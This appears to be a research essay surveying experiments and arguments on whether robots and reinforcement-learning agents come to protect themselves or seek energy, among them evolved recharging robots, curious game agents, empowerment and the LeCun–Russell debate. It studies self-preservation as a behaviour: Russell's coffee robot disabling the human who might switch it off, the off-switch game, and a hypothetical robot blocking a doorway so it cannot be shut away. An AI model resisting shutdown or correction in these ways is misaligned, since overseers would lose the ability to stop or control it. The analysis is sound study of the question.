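3. Controllers with higher scores left more copies. The algorithm swapped parts of some copies, changed some of their numbers at random, and started the next generation.

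The score for each step was

$$\Phi = V(1 - i)$$

where $V$ is the average speed of the wheels and $i$ is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, both between 0 and 1. A robot therefore scored well by driving fast and keeping away from the walls. Steps on the charging area earned nothing. Floreano and Mondada then divided each controller's total by 150, however long it had lived.

That fixed divisor is what made recharging pay. Suppose a robot earns 0.6 for each step of good driving:

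| Strategy | Steps that score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Drive well until the battery runs out | 50 | 0.2 |
| Go to the charger and stay there | Almost none | About 0 |
| Drive well, with three visits to the charger of three steps each | 141 | 0.56 |

With shorter visits, the score approaches 0.6. A robot that stays on the charger runs for the full 150 steps but scores almost nothing, so the rule did not reward survival as such. Scores were also not discounted over time. A point earned at step 140 counted as much as one earned at step 1, which is about as favourable to recharging as a scoring rule can be.

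### What the robot did

Over 240 generations, the best controllers lived longer and longer, and in the last 90 they also spent less time on the charger. When Floreano and Mondada started the final generation's best controller on the charging area, it left quickly and crossed the arena in nearly straight lines at close to full speed, turning sharply at the walls. It came back when about a tenth of its charge was left, roughly five steps before the battery would have run out, and stayed just long enough to turn round.

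They then placed the robot at four points equally far from the charger. It avoided the charging area when its battery was full and drove straight there when it had six steps of charge left. This rules out the simplest explanation, that a fast robot in a small arena will often cross the charger's corner by chance.

The robot used the lamps to find the charger. With the light tower switched off, it still drove about and turned at the walls, but it spent its last 18 steps circling in the middle of the arena, probably in search of the light. One of the five hidden units seemed to control when the robot headed for the charger. The unit's activity usually stayed low, but when the battery fell to a critical level, the activity rose until the robot reached the charger.

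A second run from different starting weights produced comparable behaviour in only 150 generations. However, when the arena contained a few small round obstacles from the beginning, the robot never learned to reach the charger regularly. Floreano and Mondada also tried adding obstacles after homing had evolved. That experiment took almost 1,000 hours, and the best robots could reach the charger from only a very few starting positions.

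The failure occurred even though a recharge was worth just as much in the cluttered arena, because it was harder for evolution to find a controller that could reach the charger there. A living room has more obstacles than that arena, so finding one that works in a home would probably be harder still.

### Instrumental, but hardly unintended

Recharging itself earned the robot no points and took a few steps of driving, but it could nearly triple the final score. The robot recharged only when its battery was low. So far, this matches what we would expect of instrumental behaviour.

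Floreano tested that flexibility further in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*. When the charger did not work, the robot arrived with an almost empty battery and drove around on the black patch until it had no charge left. When the lamps were in a different corner from the charger, the robot went to the lamps and searched there in wider loops until its battery ran out.

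The robot had only seconds of charge left and a network that could not learn, so its staying at a dead charger does not show that it was there for something other than power. Further evolution did adjust the behaviour. When Floreano restarted evolution with the lamps in a new corner, the best controllers regained their old performance within about 20 generations, compared with the original 240.

It is harder to say whether anybody intended the behaviour. Floreano and Mondada describe finding the charger and returning to it on time as sub-goals "created by the agent itself". That is fair in that the scoring rule did not specify them, but less fair to the experiment as a whole, which they designed to test whether complex behaviour could emerge without such a rule. They supplied a charger, a landmark to mark it, a sensor that could recognise it and a battery gauge. They clearly hoped the robot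 would learn to use these together, so homing does not count as unintended.

This matters less for safety than it might seem, because household robots will have much the same components. Manufacturers will include a charger, a battery gauge and some means of finding the dock because owners need them, and the manufacturers' only aim will be reliable docking.

A more serious limitation is that the habit of returning to the charger came entirely from selection among 24,000 controllers, none of which learned anything. When one ran its battery down, the workstation loaded the next. A robot learning by itself in someone's home would have to survive its early mistakes or have someone carry it back to the charger, in which case it might never need to learn the route.

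### Robots with a built-in appetite

Most robots that recharge themselves do so because somebody gave them the need. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, traces such machines back to the early days of artificial intelligence, when Walter built simple robots that explored a room and recharged at a station. Most later projects used rewards that their designers had written by hand. Yoshida proposes deriving the reward from the chance of staying alive:

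$$r_t = \log P(A_{t+1} = 1 \mid s_t)$$

Here $A_{t+1} = 1$ means that the agent is still alive at the next step, and $s_t$ is its current state. In Yoshida's simulated test, the chance of survival depended on a battery level $E$ between 0 and 100. If the agent avoided a harmful object, the formula came to

$$r_t = -\frac{(E_t - 60)^2}{1000}$$

The reward is 0 at a charge of 60 and falls to −1.6 at a charge of either 20 or 100. An agent with this reward has good reason to recharge when its charge is low and equally good reason to stop before it gets too high. One advantage of a built-in need is that the designer can set an upper limit. Resources that an agent gathers as a means to something else have no such limit, unless gathering them loses the agent more than it gains. This is why the Khepera left its charger quickly, since it earned no points while it was there.

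The largest project of this kind was the Cyber Rodents, which Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe described in 2005. Doya explains that the robots had to work under two constraints taken from living things, self-preservation and self-reproduction. Each robot was 22 cm long and had two wheels, a camera, and a magnetic jaw for latching onto battery packs in its enclosure. It received a reward when it caught one. It could also "mate" by sending its genes, a set of program parameters, to another robot by infrared.

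Robots that can earn rewards may still be inactive. MIT Technology Review's *I, Rodent* (2004) describes a visit to the laboratory, where some robots were foraging, two were circling each other, and one sat still. Doya called that one lazy because it spent no energy on getting a reward.

Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, put three of the robots in a field of 6 by 5 metres with four obstacles and many battery packs. The robots received fixed extrinsic rewards for avoiding collisions, recharging and mating. Evolution added a reward that depended on seeing battery packs and other robots. The recharging reward came only when a robot reached a pack, so the evolved reward gave it a reason to approach any pack it saw.

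The learning method is unusual because it does not simply add the rewards together. Uchibe and Doya, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*, set it out as a problem with limits:

$$\max_\theta \; g_1(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(\theta) \ge G_i \;\; \text{for } i = 2, \dots, m$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the robot's policy, $g_1$ is its average intrinsic reward, each other $g_i$ is an average extrinsic reward, and $G_i$ is the minimum the designer will accept for that reward. The robot can pursue its intrinsic reward freely as long as it meets every minimum.

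In one experiment, a simulated arm received an intrinsic reward for being near any of four objects. With no minimums, it learned to touch the objects freely. Once minimums were set, it learned within about 1,000 episodes to avoid the one harmful object. When the minimum for the one beneficial object was raised, the arm gradually stopped touching the others.

After about 130 minutes, all three Cyber Rodents were foraging well enough to keep themselves running. This foraging was not instrumental in the sense that matters here, because catching a battery pack was rewarding in itself. Uchibe and Doya call the evolved reward intrinsic, but it was not curiosity, because it depended on what was in view and not on whether the robot had anything left to learn about it. A robot could therefore keep receiving the reward from packs it had already seen many times.

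According to their discussion, a robot that had the intrinsic reward but no constraints "just wandered". This is the closest the project came to testing whether recharging would appear when nobody required it. Recharging did not appear, but I would not make much of the result.

The learning algorithm was slow, and a robot may need far more than a few hours to learn that it loses later rewards when its battery runs out.

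Evolution can also weaken a drive that a designer has built in. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), e-puck robots started with a hunger drive that pushed them to explore, with a weight set by hand at 0.6. After evolution, the weight was 0.48 in one run, 0.13 in another and −0.19 in the third. Three runs are few, but they suggest that designers who build in a drive and then evolve the controller should check how much of the drive remains.

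### How much energy is enough

The later Cyber Rodent experiments complicate the expectation that, if energy helps with almost everything, evolved robots will collect as much of it as they can.

These experiments needed far more robots than the laboratory had, so Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007), in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, had many virtual agents take turns in each robot. They evolved the agents in simulation and transferred the results to two real robots. Elfwing and Doya (2014), in *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, used only simulation and ran 70 experiments of 1,000 generations each. Groups of four robots shared an arena 2.5 metres square with between 4 and 16 energy sources. The robots reproduced by mating rather than being scored by a formula. Their chance of having offspring rose with their energy level, so they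 had to divide their time between mating and gathering energy.

The robots differed mainly in what they did when they could see both an energy source and the back of a possible mate. Foragers always went for the energy, while trackers waited for the other robot to turn round, as long as they had enough charge. Foragers took over in 33 of the 70 experiments, trackers took over in 28, and 9 ended with a mixture. In the mixed population that Elfwing and Doya studied most closely, foragers spent 77.5 per cent of their lives foraging and trackers 57.6 per cent. The mixture was stable at about one forager to three trackers, because foragers did best when there were plenty of trackers to wait for them.

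Every robot in these experiments needed energy, and almost all of them went for it when there was nothing else to pursue. But identical rules led to quite different amounts of effort spent on getting energy, and the best amount depended partly on what the other robots were doing. Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence predicts that agents will seek resources, but not how much else they will give up to get them.

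Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, went a step further and let the rewards themselves evolve from almost nothing. Their simulated agents gained energy by eating and lost it by moving or simply staying alive. Low energy made death more likely, and high energy made reproduction more likely. Each agent inherited a reward function from its parent, with small random changes:

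$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\, n_t + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}\, |a_t|$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of food items the agent has just eaten and $|a_t|$ is how hard it is driving its motors. Parents passed only the two weights to their children, so every newborn had to learn how to behave from scratch by reinforcement learning.

The reward weights started near 0. After 300 to 400 generations, the weight for food was positive for nearly all agents in all five runs, and usually above 4. The weight for movement was slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, and strongly positive in the other two, which wastes it. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a reward for moving helps newborns, which have not yet found food and would otherwise have little reason to move.

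Food had to be scarce for a large food weight to evolve regularly. In a smaller arena with the same food supply, agents lived about 19 times as long on average, and the food weight rarely grew large. When food was always concentrated in the middle of the arena, almost nothing evolved.

These agents eat because eating is rewarding, so foraging is not instrumental for any individual agent. But no designer chose that reward. At first, food only helped agents to reproduce, and selection then made them seek it for its own sake. If the same thing happened in a robot, it would keep seeking energy even after an engineer made energy less useful to it.

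An evolved reward can also endanger the agent that has it. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) added rewards for what the agents could see. Prey often evolved a negative reward for the sight of predators, but in two of five runs under the standard conditions, most prey evolved a positive one, along with a strong attraction to each other. Separate experiments replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls. Hitting a pitfall took away 10 units of energy, as much as an agent got from 10 items of food. The agents still evolved a positive reward for the sight of pitfalls in all five runs in which the population survived. Food had piled up around the pitfalls, probably because it was risky to collect, and many agents died nearby.

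### From driving to curiosity

A curious robot also stops earning reward when its battery dies, so it has the same kind of reason to recharge. The Khepera could earn points indefinitely by driving, but a curious robot runs out of things to learn.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the Khepera earns 0.6 points a step. It would collect 30 points over 50 steps and 90 over 150. Suppose a curious robot also starts at 0.6 points a step, but its reward shrinks by 5 per cent with every step as the arena becomes familiar. It would collect about 11.1 points over 50 steps and 12.0 over 150. Living three times as long earns it only 8 per cent more reward, and noise could easily hide a difference that small during selection or learning.

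A home changes more than an empty arena, so a curious household robot might fall somewhere between these two cases, depending on how often something new turns up and how far ahead the robot values novelty.

None of these experiments tested whether a robot rewarded for curiosity would learn to recharge so that it could keep exploring. OIST's Adaptive Systems Group, the Okinawa laboratory behind the Cyber Rodents, lists curiosity among the rewards that do not seem directly linked to survival, and treats the design of such rewards as an open problem. The reward functions that Kanagawa and Doya evolved had no term for novelty or learning. The closest was a reward for movement, which appeared in two of their runs, but there movement apparently served the search for food rather than the reverse.

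A researcher could start with the Khepera experiment, replacing only the score for driving with one for learning progress and keeping the battery, the lamps and the unrewarded charger. In one version the arena would stay the same, and in another the researcher would keep replacing the objects in it. If curiosity makes robots seek energy so they can keep learning, homing should evolve readily in the changing arena and weakly, or not at all, in the fixed one. If it evolved equally well in both, the robots would probably be going to the charger for some other reason, such as the changing light near the lamps.

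## Whether curious agents protect themselves or court danger

Besides running out of power, a robot can fall, crash or walk into something that destroys it. Physical robots are too expensive to destroy as often as learning would require, so most of the evidence comes from video games and simulated bodies, where an agent can die thousands of times. Some curious agents learned to stay alive, while others, trained by several of the same researchers, learned to play with the things most likely to kill them.

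### Staying alive to avoid boredom

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction-error curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a juggling task and a walking robot with eight joints. The agents saw only pixels and never received the games' points as a reward.

The researchers also removed the signal that tells a learning algorithm when a game is over. The algorithm normally counts all reward after that signal as zero, which can by itself teach an agent to survive. For example, in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent that earns 1 point for every step it is alive will score well. If its rewards are negative, it will try to end the game as soon as possible. Without the signal, the agent's estimate of future reward includes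 rewards from the next game, so it has a reason to avoid dying only if what comes afterwards earns little curiosity reward.

Burda and colleagues found that curious agents usually avoided dying in video games, because death returned them to the start, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, their clearest example, each hit removes a brick, so a long run of hits leaves an increasingly complicated pattern that is harder to predict. When the agent runs out of lives, the full wall of bricks comes back. An agent rewarded for finding patterns that are hard to predict therefore has to keep the ball in play, and it collects points as a by-product.

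The Breakout agent's survival comes closer to unintended instrumental behaviour than the humanoid's balancing did. The simulation cut off the humanoid's reward when it fell. The Breakout agent still earned some reward after it died, though less, and the experimenters had removed the game-over signal so that it would not push the agent towards survival. Nobody has shown that the behaviour changes when circumstances change. To test this, an experimenter could start every new game with a different arrangement of bricks. If the agent avoids dying because the familiar opening screen earns it little reward, it should then avoid dying much less, and might even die on purpose.

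The evidence is also weaker than the number of environments suggests, because Burda and colleagues mostly measured game scores and mention the avoidance of death only as something they noticed. The better version of their curious agent outscored an agent acting at random in 75 per cent of the Atari games, but in a few, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random. They did measure the length of rallies in two-player Pong, with one curious agent controlling both paddles. The rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator, which began cycling through background colours and stopped responding.

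### Dancing with skulls

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used a different kind of curiosity. One neural network, with random connections that never change, turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers from the screens the agent has seen. The agent's bonus is the second network's error:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat{f}(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

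Here $x_{t+1}$ is the next screen, $f$ is the fixed network and $\hat{f}$ is the one that learns. The error is large for unfamiliar screens and small for familiar ones. Because the fixed network always produces the same output for the same screen, random events distract the agent less than they do under ordinary prediction-error curiosity.

The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, a game of rooms, keys and deadly obstacles in which points can be hundreds of steps apart. Most of the agents received the game's points as well as the bonus. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often settled into playing with dangerous objects, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!. They suggest, tentatively, that this happens because dangerous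 situations are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. In one episode that they plotted in detail, the bonus also jumped on several of the occasions when the agent lost a life.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes such agents as becoming "risk seeking" once they have used up the easy intrinsic rewards. But the original observation was about the game's points, not intrinsic rewards. The algorithm treated points as ending at game over and curiosity rewards as continuing into the next game, so an agent with no more points to expect risked only some time in familiar rooms by dying.

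Burda and colleagues chose this treatment of death deliberately. They imagine a player, Alice, attempting a tricky jump towards what may be a secret room. If her future reward drops to zero at game over, she may become too cautious to try. The real penalty for dying is having to replay the earlier, duller part of the game. Agents driven by the bonus alone found more rooms when their reward continued past game over than when it stopped there, and one run found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. The researchers measured rooms and points, not deaths, so greater caution among the agents whose reward stopped is a likely but unproven explanation for the difference.

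Points were treated differently. If they also carried on past game over, an agent could collect a reward near the start, die deliberately, and collect it again forever, which would make dying the instrumental behaviour.

### What a death costs

The two sets of results fit together once the price of dying is worked out. Suppose an agent uses a discount factor of 0.99, which is what Burda and colleagues generally used for the curiosity bonus. It has reached a safe frontier, a part of the game that is still fairly new and pays 1 point of curiosity reward per step. Staying there for ever is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. If the agent dies, it spends 50 steps getting back through familiar scenes that pay 0.1 each, so its position just after death is worth

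$$0.1 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{50}}{1 - 0.99} + 0.99^{50} \times 100 \approx 64.5$$

Now suppose a nearby skull carries a 10 per cent chance of death at each step. A step beside it that pays $r$ is worth taking only if

$$r + 0.99\,(0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 64.5) > 100$$

which means that $r$ has to be more than about 4.5. If death is final, the 64.5 becomes 0 and the threshold rises to 10.9.

These thresholds depend heavily on how interesting the safe frontier still is:

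| Safe frontier pays, per step | Danger must pay more than this if death means a reset | Danger must pay more than this if death is final |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 10.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

In the bottom row, the frontier has become as dull as the opening scenes. If death leads to a reset, the agent loses no reward by dying, because it would receive 0.1 a step either way, so it will approach the skull if the skull is even slightly more interesting than everything else. The agents in Montezuma's Revenge resemble this case. In Breakout, survival keeps producing new patterns, so the agent's situation stays closer to the top row. When death is final, danger has to offer nearly 11 times as much reward as safety before the agent will choose it, however bored the agent is.

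The thresholds also depend on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0.9, those in the top row fall to about 1.8 and 1.9, because an agent that barely looks past the next 20 steps hardly distinguishes between a reset and a permanent end.

Destruction is either final or very expensive for a household robot, so by this reasoning a curious one should be careful, provided it can estimate how likely it is to be destroyed and what it would lose. The game-playing agents could learn this by dying, and a typical experiment on Montezuma's Revenge ran for almost 2 billion frames. A household robot cannot learn this way, so unless it has a model that predicts the damage from a fall, it may explore the stairs simply because they are the least familiar place in the house.

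### Exploring until something goes wrong

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent that explores thoroughly enough will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated if it can learn about destruction only by risking it.

The theorem covers agents that are guaranteed to behave optimally in the long run. Let $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the future reward that an agent can expect in environment $\nu$, given its policy $\pi$ and everything that has happened to it before time $t$. Let $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the most that any policy could expect from the same point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

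$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \right] = 0$$

with probability 1 in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. This is a weaker demand than it looks, because it compares the agent only with what is possible from where it now stands. An agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if it makes the best of the pit.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

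1. Suppose the agent steps off a certain kind of ledge ten times and then never again, although it keeps coming across such ledges.
2. There is a possible environment that matches the agent's experience exactly but pays the maximum reward for ever after the eleventh step. Nothing that has happened to the agent rules this out.
3. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent has to try an eleventh time. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts.
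4. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 per cent, and its chance of surviving an endless series is zero.

The agent avoids destruction only if it runs out of opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this being incapacitated, because in the real world an agent with no way left to destroy itself has lost much of its power to do anything else. They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose behaviour is optimal only on average over time.

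Both results assume that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could safely stop exploring. Neither result establishes how soon destruction comes, so a robot with a ten-year working life might explore in this way and wear out first. The agents explore to find ordinary reward rather than intrinsic reward, although two of the three designs that Cohen and colleagues discuss do so by seeking information, much as a curious robot does.

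Most of the danger comes from the guarantee. AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis by its probability, has no such guarantee and may stop exploring. In a simplified example, an agent can take a certain reward of 0.5 per step or try a second option that gives no reward until some unknown time and 1 per step after that, if it ever gives any. At the start, one try raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, the expected value of another is at most about 0.46, so the agent gives up. People also leave some possibilities unexplored. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether a jump from high enough up would turn into flight, but never tested it.

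They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. Because the mentor does the exploring, the robot is only as safe as its mentor, who must be available whenever the robot hands over control.

### Agents that want to keep moving

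An agent can avoid learning about death the hard way if it starts with a model that includes it. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, gave simulated agents a drive for variety in what they do and what happens to them. They call it the maximum occupancy principle. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left( \alpha H(A \mid s_t) + \beta H(S' \mid s_t, a_t) \right)\right]$$

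where $H(A \mid s_t)$ is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the agent's next action and $H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the entropy of the outcome. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts. With $\alpha = 1$, choosing evenly among nine possible moves is worth $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 points. A dead agent has one option, staying dead, which is worth nothing for ever.

Unlike curiosity, this drive does not fade with experience. In one test, an agent lived in four rooms with food in the corners and lost a unit of energy at every step. It wandered through all the rooms when it had plenty of energy, but went straight to the food when its energy was low. In another test, a simulated cat chased a mouse that had to leave its home to eat. The mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle and slipped back to the unguarded food. It ran from the cat when well fed, but risked being caught when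 close to starving.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested a simulated four-legged robot, which "died" if its torso touched the ground or rose too high. With no task reward, it learned to steady itself and walk, and sometimes to jump or spin. They then added food and an energy supply that could run out. When the robot started far from the food, it walked straight there, then wandered off again after eating.

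These agents were not directly rewarded for eating or staying upright, but doing so allowed them to keep acting, and the mouse weighed the risk of starvation against the danger from the cat, which no fixed habit could do. The first three conditions for unintended instrumental behaviour therefore seem well met. The fourth is harder to establish, because the researchers wrote death into each environment as a state with no choices, and they acknowledge that their framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct". *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* also argues that these agents seem goal-directed only because the division of the system into actions and states already contains such an instinct. That is a fair criticism of any claim that survival behaviour arose without being built in. But every simulation of a mortal robot has to represent death somehow, and a state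 in which the robot can do nothing is a natural way to do it.

The drive can also shorten an agent's life. In a test of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the controls failed at random on one half of the track. Agents with a higher $\beta$, which gives more weight to unpredictable outcomes, spent more time there, and some died considerably sooner. Far-sighted agents did better in the four rooms, spending less time in a room that moved them at random, where they could not reliably reach food.

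More recent work extends these tests but is still done in simulation. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) gives the agent noisy observations, so it must estimate its situation, and finds that the agent's energy level still strongly affects how it explores around food. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* considers adding limits such as scarce energy to the artificial environments where intrinsically motivated agents develop.

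### Agents that avoid surprises

Self-protection is easiest to produce with surprise minimisation. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, gave each agent a density model, a running estimate of how probable each state is, based on the states it has met so far in the current episode. The reward is

$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the new state and $\theta_{t-1}$ stands for the model's settings just before the agent reached it. The policy also takes those settings as an input, so the agent can learn to act in ways that make its own future more predictable.

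Suppose a humanoid's hips have averaged 1 metre above the floor, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and that the model uses a normal distribution. Keeping the hips at 1 metre earns about 1.4 points, while collapsing to 0.3 metres earns about −23. But a humanoid that has spent the whole episode lying down, with its hips at 0.3 metres and the same spread, earns 1.4 for staying there and −23 for standing up. The reward is higher for familiar states, which are safe only if the agent has been safe so far.

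In two scenarios based on the shooting game Doom, the agents learned to dodge the fireballs that enemies threw. When the simulated humanoid started out sliding towards a cliff, it learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge. On a pedestal, it learned to keep its footing while objects hit it and random forces pushed it. On a small treadmill, it learned to jump forward to stay on longer, though it needed an added novelty bonus to learn to walk well.

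Berseth and colleagues ran the same tests on novelty-seeking agents, including some driven by network distillation. The humanoids jumped off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled around on the treadmill, which let them fall in more varied ways. In Doom, the novelty-seeking agents took more damage as training went on.

Most of this self-protection is directly rewarded, so it isn't instrumental. A fall is unfamiliar, for example, and lowers the agent's reward immediately. A haunted-house test came closer to instrumental behaviour. The agent had to look for doors, which changed places between episodes, to reach a room that its pursuers could not enter. Searching was more surprising than staying put, and raised the reward only later. However, the agent found the safe room only when the researchers added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, and that bonus may have rewarded the search directly.

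The drive also needs a world that keeps disturbing the agent. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) shows this with a small maze where nothing moves. A surprise-minimising agent has no reason to act there, so it stays still. Being switched off would be an extreme case of stillness, and a surprise-minimising robot might earn a high reward for it if the reward still counted a blank camera image as an observation.

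### Whether self-preservation has to be built in

In their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that machines will not want to survive unless somebody makes them want to. Animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured ancestors that had them. AI systems did not evolve this way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

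Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, disagreed in an online exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He describes a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the human would intervene with probability $p$, the robot succeeds with probability $1-p$ without pressing the button and with probability 1 after pressing it. The robot therefore does best by pressing the button, however small $p$ is, although nobody gave it an instinct to survive. Russell and his co-authors had reached a similar conclusion about robots that can disable their own off switch in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016). Their remedy is to leave the robot unsure what people want, so that it learns something useful when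 a person reaches for the switch.

Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they fight back. In the example, if pressing the button has a probability $q$ of ruining the errand, the robot should press it only when $q$ is less than $p$. LeCun added that designers would include safeguards, that the robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee, and that instrumental aims are much weaker than hardwired ones.

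The Breakout agents count against the idea that a drive to survive has to be built in. They had not evolved, they received no reward for staying alive, and the researchers had removed the one signal from which they would have learned to do so. The Khepera robot that drove back to its charger is weaker evidence against Zador and LeCun's view, because selection had shaped its behaviour.

Russell's position also has a problem. In an interview that LeCun quoted during the exchange, Russell claimed that a machine given "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself. A humanoid that throws itself off a cliff to seek variety is a counterexample, at least where falling provides that variety and the simulation restarts afterwards. The coffee example is mathematically correct, but it assumes that switching the robot off would stop it from getting the coffee. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*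 (2026) argues more carefully that a capable system may have a reason to stay active if doing so helps it complete its goal. The game results fit this narrower claim well.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues provide some support for LeCun's claim that instrumental aims are weaker. They compared their agents, which needed survival only as a means, with agents that earned 1 point for every step alive. On the cart, the agents rewarded for survival held the pole almost upright, as far from failure as possible, while the others swung it from side to side. The agents rewarded for survival also lived longer, so the researchers had to add random actions to bring their lifespans down to match. Engineers who want a robot to protect itself also train it to do so directly. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) describes a robot trained to soften its falls and land in a chosen pose, and *Discovering Self-Protective Falling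 Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a humanoid that earns reward for limiting damage to its body. Such rewards need careful design. When the researchers rewarded that humanoid for bracing with its arms, it pushed them out straight against the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints.

The point about delivered coffee applies less well to curious robots. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* repeats the reassurance that properly designed AI systems have conditional, externally controlled goals. But a curious robot can't complete its goal with a single errand, so it has a reason to survive for as long as it expects to find something new.

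*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* argues that both sides missed the useful question of how probable it is, in a given environment, that seeking power is optimal or that an agent will learn to do it. An agent may not learn to seek power even where doing so is optimal. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once, so a player must save two keys for the final two doors. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will hold back resources in this way. But the agents driven by network distillation opened the nearer doors, which brought more reward in the short run, and only rarely, by luck, had enough keys left to finish the level.

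## Empowerment, a drive that rewards control directly

A curious robot has a reason to stay in operation only while it expects to find something new. Empowerment gives a robot a more lasting reason, because it rewards control rather than learning. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a single measure of advantages as different as money in a bank account, status among chimpanzees and sugar around a bacterium. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

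### How to calculate empowerment

The empowerment of a robot in state $r$ is

$$\mathfrak{E}(r) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S \mid r), \qquad I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions and $S$ is what the robot observes after the last of them. $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about that observation when the sequence is unknown, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. Their difference is the mutual information, which measures how far the actions determine the observation. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing sequences, so empowerment depends on what the robot could do next, not on what it actually does.

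If each sequence has one certain result, $H(S \mid A)$ is zero and the formula reduces to

$$\mathfrak{E} = \log_2 N$$

where $N$ is the number of outcomes that the robot can reach and its sensors can tell apart. A robot in the middle of a room that can reach 16 such outcomes has 4 bits of empowerment. In a corner, where it can reach only 4, it has 2 bits. Once someone switches it off, there is 1 outcome whatever happens, and $\log_2 1$ is 0.

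Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose a robot can move to any of four squares, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. If it slips one time in ten and lands on one of the other three squares, its empowerment falls to about 1.4 bits. If it lands on a random square every time, it has none. A robot that seeks empowerment therefore has no reason to watch the random screen that can trap a robot seeking prediction error. But Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) point out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that an unexplored place can look noisy simply because the robot's model of it is poor, so the robot may avoid somewhere it could control quite well.

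A robot's empowerment also depends on what it knows. On an endless grid, a robot that can move in four directions has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows where it is, but none if it doesn't, because it then can't predict where any move will take it.

The main practical difficulty is the number of action sequences. A robot with five possible actions at each step has almost 10 million possible ten-step sequences, so researchers usually look only a short way ahead or use approximations.

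### Survival as part of the reward

Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, and say that maximising empowerment provides "a natural drive for death aversion". This makes it hard to call self-protection unintended in a robot rewarded for empowerment. Staying switched on and keeping options open are very close to what the reward measures, so they don't meet the first of the four conditions for unintended instrumental behaviour. They arguably don't meet the fourth either, because the measure's developers described the effect in print.

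A robot's particular methods could still surprise its designers. A household robot might learn to park in a doorway so that nobody can shut it in a cupboard. This would still be a problem for its owners, even though it follows from the reward function.

Even with this reward, a robot might protect itself poorly. Suppose it has ten steps of charge left, and the charger is in the corner, where its empowerment is only 2 bits. If the robot moves to wherever its empowerment over the next three steps is highest, it will stay in the middle of the room. Ten steps of charge are enough for any three-step plan, so the low battery doesn't affect the calculation yet. By the time it does, the charger may be out of reach.

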